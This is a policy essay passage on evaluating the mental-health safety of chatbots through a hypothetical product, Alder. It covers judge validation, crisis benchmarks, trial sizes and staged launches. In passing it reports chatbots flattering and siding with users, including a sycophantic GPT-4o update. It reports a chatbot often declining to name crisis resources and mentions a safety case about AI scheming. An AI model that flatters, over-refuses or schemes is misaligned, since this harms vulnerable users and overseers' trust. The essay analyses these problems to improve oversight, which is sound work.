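The results are useful only if the judge agrees with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked this for an earlier version of the test with ten profiles. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Agreement was relatively low in the first attempt, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), so clearer rules and training probably explain part of the improvement. All six clinicians worked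 for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test and employs all the researchers who ran the study, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

Strong overall agreement can hide serious errors. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between ratings of "best practice" and "high potential for harm." The model acting as judge missed between 15% and 23% of clinicians' ratings of potentially very harmful, depending on which model was used.

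The main judge in the study caught roughly 80% of dangerous responses and wrongly flagged roughly 5% of acceptable ones. At those rates, if Alder responded dangerously in 2% of test conversations, the judge would flag 6.5% of them, and three-quarters of those flags would be false. If the maker then halved the rate of dangerous responses to 1%, the flagged share would fall only to about 5.8%. The judge can find failures for clinicians to check, but it can't establish on its own that Alder responds well to 98% of users in crisis.

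The simulated users have weaknesses too. Clinicians found their communication only somewhat realistic. In just 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings, the users disclosed suicidal thoughts as openly as their instructions specified. This matters because people who say little are the hardest to help. None of the ten profiles in the validation study described someone under 18. The 100 newer profiles mainly reflect American users, and the test exists only in English. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test cannot show the effects of long-term memory over several weeks. Because the profiles are public, a company could train its chatbot to do well with them.

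*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* covers a wider range of harms. The researchers started with 18 reported cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide, and used GPT-5 to expand them into 2,160 scenarios. In each, the simulated user's messages grew more severe, following published descriptions of how such conditions develop. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

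GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 performed worst at the first stage of a crisis, before the danger was obvious. GPT-5's replies made matters worse 21% of the time at that stage and 7% of the time at the fourth. For Gemma 3, the figures were 51% and 32%. A test that used only explicit crises would have missed these early failures.

These percentages do not estimate how often chatbots harm real users, because all the scenarios came from cases that had ended badly. No clinicians checked the judge's ratings. The judge was told how each scenario was expected to end but could not see the earlier conversation, so it may have faulted a chatbot for missing a danger that the user had not yet revealed. OpenAI models wrote the messages and judged the replies, and an OpenAI model scored best. The researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced bias but doubt that it explains the other models' poor results.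 Alder's maker could still use the scenarios to look for dangers it had overlooked.

### When distress emerges gradually

People rarely announce a crisis in one clear message. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether assistants respond differently when signs of a crisis are spread across a conversation instead of appearing together. They wrote a script of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appeared in the last message. In the other, one sign appeared in every fifth message, starting with the first. Two mental health support workers set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario.

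GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when all the signs were in one message, and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out.

GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers had a demanding standard and usually wanted a firmer response. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and extra safeguards that companies add to their products. The user's messages were fixed, so a chatbot that asked whether the user was all right got another question about the task. Even with these limitations, the experiment shows that a high score on explicit crises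 is poor evidence for the claim that Alder recognizes users in crisis. Alder's maker would have to test separately whether it recognizes a crisis that a user reveals gradually.

### Limits of judges and benchmarks

AI judges have biases. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) cites research showing that they tend to prefer longer answers and that small changes in their instructions can alter their verdicts. In the paper's own tests, having another model correct the judge, or taking a majority vote, matched human safety labels better than a single judgment did. Letting models debate caught more problems but flagged too many borderline replies. The human labels came from a general safety dataset, not from clinicians reading crisis conversations. Several judges may also miss the same problems, so Alder's maker would still need clinicians to check a sample.

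A benchmark can also become too easy. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave four published safety tests to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and to several general-purpose models. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so passing those two does little to distinguish a safe chatbot from a dangerous one.

Other scores are ambiguous. Ash gave far fewer direct answers to questions about suicide than OpenAI's models did. That is reassuring when an answer could help someone come to harm, but Ash also answered directly in only 25 of 100 attempts when asked for the best online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts, compared with 93 for GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues accept that Ash's low rate could reflect either good judgment or indiscriminate avoidance.

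### How monitoring studies count what they miss

The same study examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Ash can give users crisis contacts, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and can display a banner with the same contacts. The researchers looked for failures using an AI judge, which flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. The classifier had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis contacts in 77 of those 80, which left three failures, all involving self-harm without confirmed suicide risk.

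Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. However, the clinicians had found no risk in 264 of the 800. Excluding those, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.56%, assuming the classifier was right every time.

The judge could have missed some conversations, so clinicians also read 600 chosen at random, without seeing how the software had labeled them. Six involved a risk, and Ash had given crisis contacts in all six. The researchers calculate from zero failures in 600 that Ash misses a risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is low partly because 594 of the conversations contained no risk to miss. Only the other six are evidence about users in crisis, and zero failures in six is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%. To show a rate below 2%, clinicians would need about 150 risky conversations without a failure. If 1% of conversations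 involve a risk, they would have to read about 15,000 to find that many.

Real conversations contain things that test writers would be unlikely to invent. One Ash user had made up a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how serious the urge was. The classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and gave crisis contacts. However, the study included only users who had agreed to share their data, and it did not track whether they used the crisis contacts they were given. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from the company.

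*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of 352,649 conversations with a coaching chatbot. Grow Therapy, a company that connects patients with therapists, offers the chatbot to clients between sessions. One AI system monitors each conversation for danger and can pause it and alert the client's therapist. Another scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians then read a selection that favors safety incidents, low scores and unusually long conversations, plus a random sample of the rest.

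The clinicians found problems that the maker could fix. The safety system was interrupting people who described panic symptoms and sending them to crisis services unnecessarily. The chatbot was also siding with clients in disputes with other people, partly because its memory of earlier conversation led it to adopt their view over time. When Grow Therapy gave it less of that history, its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. This is good evidence that memory can affect how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, and the safety case for Alder would have to consider that effect.

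Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This is weak evidence that the monitoring catches most problems, because they don't report how many it missed. For example, if it flagged 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians would find problems in 40% of those and 10% of the rest, it would catch 2,000 conversations with problems and miss 9,500.

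The study also reports that clients' language became more positive by the end of 62% of conversations, according to automated scoring, but flattery might have the same effect. The researchers report no clinical outcomes, and every client had a therapist, whereas most of Alder's users would not. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the other is collaborating with it on research.

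Alder's maker could measure how much its monitoring misses by planting staged conversations with known risks and counting how many the system misses. Alder also has enough users for its maker to notice changes in a rare problem. If 0.07% of its 10 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, that is 7,000 people a week, and a rise of 20% would add 1,400. Chance alone would not produce that rise, though a change in the detector might. Fern, the invented companion app, might have only 10,000 users. It would have about seven such users a week, and its maker could easily mistake a real rise of 20% for chance.

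### How to design a trial

Alder's top claim compares people who can use the chatbot emotionally with people whose version helps only with practical tasks. The most direct test would randomly assign willing adults to one version or the other for a year. Some people in the task-only group would confide in another chatbot. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other confided in a chatbot, the measured effect would be only about half as large as if everyone in the first group did and nobody in the second did, and the trial would need about four times as many people to detect it.

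A maker could also randomize a single feature, for instance by giving half of a group of new users a version without long-term memory. This would show whether memory makes Alder safer or more dangerous, but not whether emotional use is safe in general. Companies already run similar comparisons. Grow Therapy, for example, tests new versions of its chatbot's instructions on real clients and judges them by quality scores, safety measures and clients' mood and progress. A safety case would need such tests to measure clinical outcomes as well. Existing users may rely on a feature, so researchers should remove it from their accounts gradually, if at all.

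If a trial excludes people with a history of psychosis or recent suicidal thoughts, its results will not apply to them. Researchers should not encourage these people to start using a chatbot that might make them worse, but they could recruit those who already use one and randomly offer half of them a version with stronger safeguards. Participants would need regular contact with a clinician, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial early. Children would need a separate trial, with their parents' consent.

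Researchers could follow people for a year, the period in Alder's claim, measuring them at three, six and twelve months. They could measure them again some weeks after they stop using Alder, when dependence may be easiest to see. They should keep following people who quit early and count them in their assigned group, because otherwise those who felt worse and left would be missing from the results.

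For depression and anxiety, researchers can use standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, but these can miss rarer and more serious outcomes. A trial of Alder should also count suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions, and ask how often people see friends and family. Interviewers who do not know which version a person used should judge the unclear cases. Few chatbots have undergone a trial like this. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 16% of studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 50% of studies of older, rule-based chatbots.

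Some harms may take longer to appear than any practical trial could last. In a cohort study, researchers could follow tens of thousands of users and non-users for years and, with their consent, check their health records. A cohort can also include people whom a trial would exclude. But because people who are already unwell seek out chatbots, researchers would have to measure distress before emotional use begins and often afterward.

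### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

A study in which nobody comes to harm does not show that the risk is zero. If each of n people has a probability p of suffering a harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

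If none of the 981 people in the four-week ChatGPT trial had come to serious harm, the true rate over four weeks could still have been as high as 0.3%. Among a billion users, that would be three million people. To rule out a harm that affects more than 1 person in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 people and no cases. These figures are valid only if researchers notice every case and the participants resemble the users. If they noticed only half of the cases, the highest plausible rate would double.

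The rule of three suits a harm that would hardly ever occur without the chatbot. Psychosis, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions happen anyway, so researchers have to detect a difference between two groups. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 0.5% of adults would be admitted to a psychiatric hospital in a year without Alder, and 0.6% with it, the trial would need about 86,000 people per group, or 172,000 in all. Among a million people who use Alder emotionally, the same difference would mean 1,000 extra admissions a year.

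A trial can be much smaller if it concentrates on people at higher risk. If their admission rate rose from 5% to 6%, just over 8,000 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. But the result might not apply to anyone else, and the researchers would be studying the people Alder could hurt most.

The separate limits for vulnerable groups in Alder's top claim are particularly hard to meet. A trial with about 6,000 people per group can test the one-point margin for severe distress if the usual rate is 4%. For people with a history of psychosis, whose rate in the earlier example was 20%, testing the same margin would take about 25,000 people per group, which is probably impractical. Testing a five-point margin would take about 1,000 per group. A regulator would have to accept a wider margin, accept weaker evidence or keep emotional use restricted for people with a history of psychosis.

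### What a maker can show before launch

Before launch, Alder's maker can show how Alder responds in thousands of simulated conversations, including long ones and ones in which distress emerges slowly. The maker can measure how well Alder's age detector works. It can also disclose how it trained Alder and what its managers earn bonuses for, since no conversation test can show whether the maker profits from dependence. If it is willing to wait, it can run a year-long trial large enough to detect common harms.

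Rare harms, effects over many years, and how millions of people use Alder will become clear only after launch. The table lists the evidence that could support each claim.

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Evidence after launch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder responds well in a crisis | Simulated conversations with explicit and gradual disclosure, checked by clinicians | Clinicians' review of a large random sample of conversations | Whether people reach help |
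| It does not reinforce delusions | Long simulations with memory switched on | Monitoring, with health records where users consent | Whether its replies cause or prolong illness |
| Reliance and displacement stay within limits | A trial lasting several months or a year | Trials of single features, and cohorts | Effects over years, and where to set the limits |
| It identifies minors and treats them differently | Tests of the age detector and the children's settings | Checks on how many minors it misses | How those minors fare |
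| Training and revenue do not reward dependence | Training records, bonus rules and tests for sycophancy | Comparison of new versions with old ones | Indirect rewards that nobody has noticed |
| The maker will notice harm and stop it | Drills with planted conversations | Records of how quickly it found and fixed problems | Harm that leaves no trace in a conversation |
| Severe distress stays within the margin | A year-long trial against the task-only version | Larger trials and cohorts | Rare harms and small vulnerable groups |

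A gradual launch can expose fewer people before this later evidence arrives. Suppose the maker gives a new emotional feature to 30,000 users for a year and follows all of them. If none suffers a serious harm that is very rare without the feature, the true rate of that harm is probably below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the feature would harm about 30 people at this stage, compared with about 10,000 if all 10 million users received it at once.

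## Who would check the case, and when it would lapse

The maker of Alder, the hypothetical general-purpose chatbot, would choose the evidence for its own safety case and would want it to show that Alder is safe. The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them are prone to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that a system is safe and overlooking the rest.

### The Nimrod's safety case

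On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case essentially a "paperwork" exercise and found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

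Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explained that the military had left the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks still lacked a proper remedy, including the one that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe, auditors checked procedures more than substance, and the finished documents sat unused on shelves.

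Alder's maker could repeat these mistakes by hiring consultants to write a long document without input from the clinicians and support staff who read Alder's worst conversations.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that review solves the problem. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examines safety cases, and she later summarized her objections in a message to an engineers' mailing list (Leveson 2014). She argues that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, and that no regulator can be expert in every kind of argument a company might make. Regulators may also have too few staff. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, and points out that hardly anyone has tested whether safety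 cases work better.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a capable regulator counters the bias by challenging each case rigorously. He agreed that good evidence is scarce, but cited a 2003 review in which some companies said they had never examined their operations systematically until they wrote a safety case.

Safety-case researchers take the objection seriously. Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias credible, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

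Prescriptive rules would not be enough for chatbots, because few people have used them long enough for regulators to know which rules prevent harm. But Leveson's point about staffing is hard to answer, since a regulator could face hundreds of companion apps. The regulator could require full safety cases from the most widely used chatbots and give the rest a short list of fixed rules. Wilkinson notes that offshore regulators in Britain and Australia already combine safety cases with fixed rules.

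### Reviewers, counter-evidence and registered plans

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to write its own safety cases, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. For Alder, people who know the product should write the case, and people independent of its maker should try to refute it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how this can work. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI system was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers each checked every step in a separate branch of the argument, then criticized each other's work. They found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved objections. If a leading AI company can leave such gaps in a case about catastrophic risk, Alder's maker could easily do the same in one about loneliness and distress.

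Reviewers can judge only what they know about, so the maker should also have to record evidence against its own case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that published excerpts from such cases often mentioned no defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt the case. The law could require Alder's maker to list every study it started, including unfavorable and abandoned ones, along with serious complaints and objections from its own staff, and to answer each one. It would also need penalties for omissions and protection for employees who report them.

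A third remedy is for the maker to register a public, dated study plan before a trial begins. The plan would name the main outcome, the comparator, the margin, the vulnerable groups and the length of the study. Without a plan, the maker could measure many outcomes and report only the best. If a chatbot has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit.

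Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found suggestive evidence that registering a trial's main outcome in advance matters. Of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, when researchers had to register. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that drop.

### What companies publish now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the results of safety tests on their models in documents called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compares two versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the updated version scored 0.976 on emotional reliance and 0.926 on mental health, up from 0.507 and 0.273 for the earlier version.

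These scores measure how often ChatGPT's replies complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI created the tests, and language models graded the replies. The company cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, so nobody can calculate from them how many users received a bad reply. The scores also do not show whether fewer users became dependent on ChatGPT.

In a summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and keeps to age-appropriate limits more consistently. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning to its section on alignment tests that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting. That warning also applies to tests on distress.

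Anthropic tests how Claude responds to conversations about suicide and self-harm and how sycophantic it is, and one of its system cards also lists a test on disordered eating. Anthropic sometimes discloses poor results, as when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and reported that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It said it had largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its users might not benefit from the change. For the next version, Anthropic again found that the system prompt on its website improved how the model handled harmful requests there.

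Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported general safety results as changes from an earlier model, so readers could see whether a score had improved but not how often the model failed.

Outsiders have to take most of these figures on trust, because they cannot rerun the companies' private tests on the same version of the product.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders can still run their own tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections, on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk," basing the rating on more than 4,000 prompts. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used the same prompts before and after the launch.

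After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, but no parent received an alert. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage settings, even when testers said they were 13. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play.

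OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before its parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode, but the parental controls may still not have been active. OpenAI's objection seems to apply mainly to the missing alerts, since ChatGPT can refer a teenager to a crisis line without involving a parent.

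OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media. The harsh rating suggests that the money did not buy a favorable result here, but a regulator should not have to rely on an evaluator to resist its funder's influence. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator.

### Access for evaluators and researchers

Stanford HAI (2025), a comment to the FDA from researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and two other universities, called for a designated third-party evaluator of mental health chatbots. The researchers suggested copying the face recognition testing program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Companies submit their software to NIST, which tests it for accuracy and for bias between groups.

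A chatbot evaluator could likewise give every company the same unpublished test conversations, so companies couldn't train their models to pass. But clinicians can disagree about whether a reply was helpful, whereas a face either matches a photograph or does not. Stanford HAI warns that such tests measure a model's behavior and cannot support claims about clinical outcomes. The evaluator could therefore check how Alder responds in a crisis, but someone would still have to run a trial to test the top claim.

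The evaluator would also need access to the version people use. Researchers usually test models through an interface for software developers, which may lack the memory, personality settings and latest updates of the public chatbot. Stanford HAI wants companies to provide a similar interface to the public version. Such access would help settle disputes like the one over ChatGPT for Teens, because the evaluator could confirm which protections were active. The evaluator should still run some tests through ordinary accounts, in case a company treats official testers differently.

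Researchers who study users' health need data that test accounts cannot supply. The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible model. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A chatbot law could similarly let approved researchers request data on long-term use, and require them to get users' consent before linking conversations to health records.

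Users, families, clinicians and companies could also report serious harm to a public registry like the one Orben and Matias propose. Each report would include the chatbot's version and whether features such as memory were on. Ten similar reports soon after an update would be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove that the update caused the harm.

### Privacy and cost

A conversation about suicide or an affair is among the most private records a company can hold, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think strangers will read what they write. Removing names does not protect them enough, because the details of a story can still identify someone.

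But many checks need no private conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute used its own test accounts, and an evaluator could examine Alder's training records and bonus rules without seeing any user's messages. For questions that require real conversations, researchers could run their analysis on the company's computers and receive only totals. Clinicians would still have to read some transcripts to check those totals, preferably transcripts from users who had agreed to share them. Those users may differ from everyone else, so protecting privacy will sometimes weaken the evidence.

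Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. A trial that tests Alder's one-point margin for severe distress needs about 12,000 people. If following each person for a year costs $200, the trial costs $2.4 million, or 24 cents for each of Alder's 10 million weekly users. The same trial would cost Fern, the invented companion app, $240 for each of its 10,000 users, and it would need more people than Fern has.

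A regulator could let Fern's maker use a five-point margin while Fern remains small. That trial would need about 480 people and cost $96,000. The wider margin could allow up to 500 extra cases of severe distress among Fern's 10,000 users, compared with 100 under the stricter one. Fern's small size limits the total harm, but each user would have weaker protection than an Alder user, and the maker should have to tell them so. Several small companies could also share a trial of a common feature, such as daily messages, though the result might not apply equally to all their apps.

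### When the case should lapse

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's account, the update had done well in internal evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

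A safety case could have made this mistake less likely. The testers' unease was a possible defeater, and a duty to record counter-evidence would have required someone to answer it before launch. The positive user test was weak evidence of safety, because people tend to like flattery. The model was also still called GPT-4o, so a rule that a case lapses only when a company releases a model with a new name would not have covered the update.

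A newer model may be safer in one respect and less safe in another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted conversations about mental health or companionship, running each one five times per model. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on crisis detection (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 versus 9.70), and their overall scores were nearly the same.

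Scores differed much more in individual conversations. In one about a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early on, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In one about panic attacks, the score for advice safety fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. The study used the developers' interface, not ChatGPT, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the results may not apply to the full model. They are still a good reason not to rely on one average to decide whether an old safety case covers a new model.

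*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* observes that many engineers have no methodical way to work out how a change affects a safety argument. For Alder, the maker could record in advance which claims each kind of change puts in doubt:

| Change | Claims in doubt | Evidence needed to renew them |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All claims about Alder's replies, and the top claim | A full set of test conversations, then a staged launch |
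| Longer memory | Delusions and reliance | Long test conversations with memory on, and a trial that randomizes memory |
| New user group, such as teenagers | Crises, reliance and the top claim | A separate trial with that group |
| Advertising, or charging by the minute | Training and revenue | New bonus and training records, and a check on whether conversations get longer |
| No change to Alder, but much more emotional use | The top claim | A new survey of users, and a larger study if they differ from earlier ones |

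If Alder's maker changes its business model so that it earns more when lonely people talk for longer, its claim that revenue does not reward dependence is no longer true, even if the software has not changed.

The maker should not be the only judge of whether a change is large enough to matter, because it has a reason to call changes minor. Legally required assessments in China and California also restart after significant changes. The evaluator could run a fixed set of unpublished tests on every update and suspend the affected claims if any important score fell by more than an agreed amount. It should compare each update with both the previous version and the version in the original trial, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed.

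A year-long trial for every model would be impractical because the model might be obsolete before the trial ended. The maker could instead run a continuous trial, giving a small random share of consenting users the task-only version while the others receive each update. This would show whether emotional use of Alder as a whole remained within the margin, though it might not identify which update caused a problem. The case should also expire on a fixed date unless the maker renews it.

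### A staged launch with rules for stopping

Suppose Alder's maker wants to add a longer memory. It could agree the following stages with the evaluator:

1. For a month, 3,000 adults have the new memory. Clinicians read every conversation that the monitoring system flags, plus a random sample. The launch stops if Alder brings up a delusion from an earlier conversation and endorses it.
2. For the next six months, 30,000 adults have the new memory and 30,000 similar adults do not. The launch stops if signs of psychosis or mania are twice as common with the memory, or if severe distress exceeds the margin.
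3. Another 300,000 adults receive it, again with a comparison group of the same size. The launch stops if signs of psychosis or mania are a fifth more common with the memory.

Larger stages let the maker detect smaller effects. At OpenAI's estimated rate for ChatGPT, about 21 of the 30,000 users in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new memory doubled that number, the maker would soon notice. A rise of a fifth would add only about four people a week, which could easily be chance. With 300,000 users in each group, the same rise would add about 42 people a week, and the maker could probably detect it within a month or two.

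The maker should agree to these rules before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away bad ones. An independent committee should apply the rules. The committee also needs to guard against false alarms. If it tests the accumulating results ten times, at the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of raising an alarm over a harmless feature. Clinical trials limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks.

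Stopping can mean closing the feature to new users or taking it away from people who already have it. Users lose much less in the first case, so the committee could act on something like Orben and Matias's minimum viable evidence. Taking a feature away should require stronger proof unless the danger is immediate.

### Withdrawing a familiar model

Rollback, or returning users to an earlier version, works only if the maker has kept that version running and it is safer. If Keeman and Keeman's results hold for real users, moving ChatGPT from GPT-5-mini back to GPT-4o would make its advice safer, but it would miss more crises.

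Users may also grieve for the version they lose. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after complaints. According to Keeman and Keeman, thousands of people protested when the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, and some called newer models cold or soulless. The three models in the study had almost identical empathy scores, between 8.73 and 8.83. The protesters may still have been right, since a person can miss a familiar tone or sense of humor that an empathy score does not measure.

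When a danger is not urgent, Alder's maker could announce a withdrawal months ahead, let people try the new version while they still have the old one, and transfer their saved memories. It could also withdraw the old version from randomly chosen groups at different times. Researchers could then compare people who had lost it with people who still had it to measure the harm the withdrawal itself causes.

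A dangerous update leaves no time for this, so the maker needs to find problems early. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, before most users could have grown attached to it. GPT-4o had been available for well over a year by the time of the protests.
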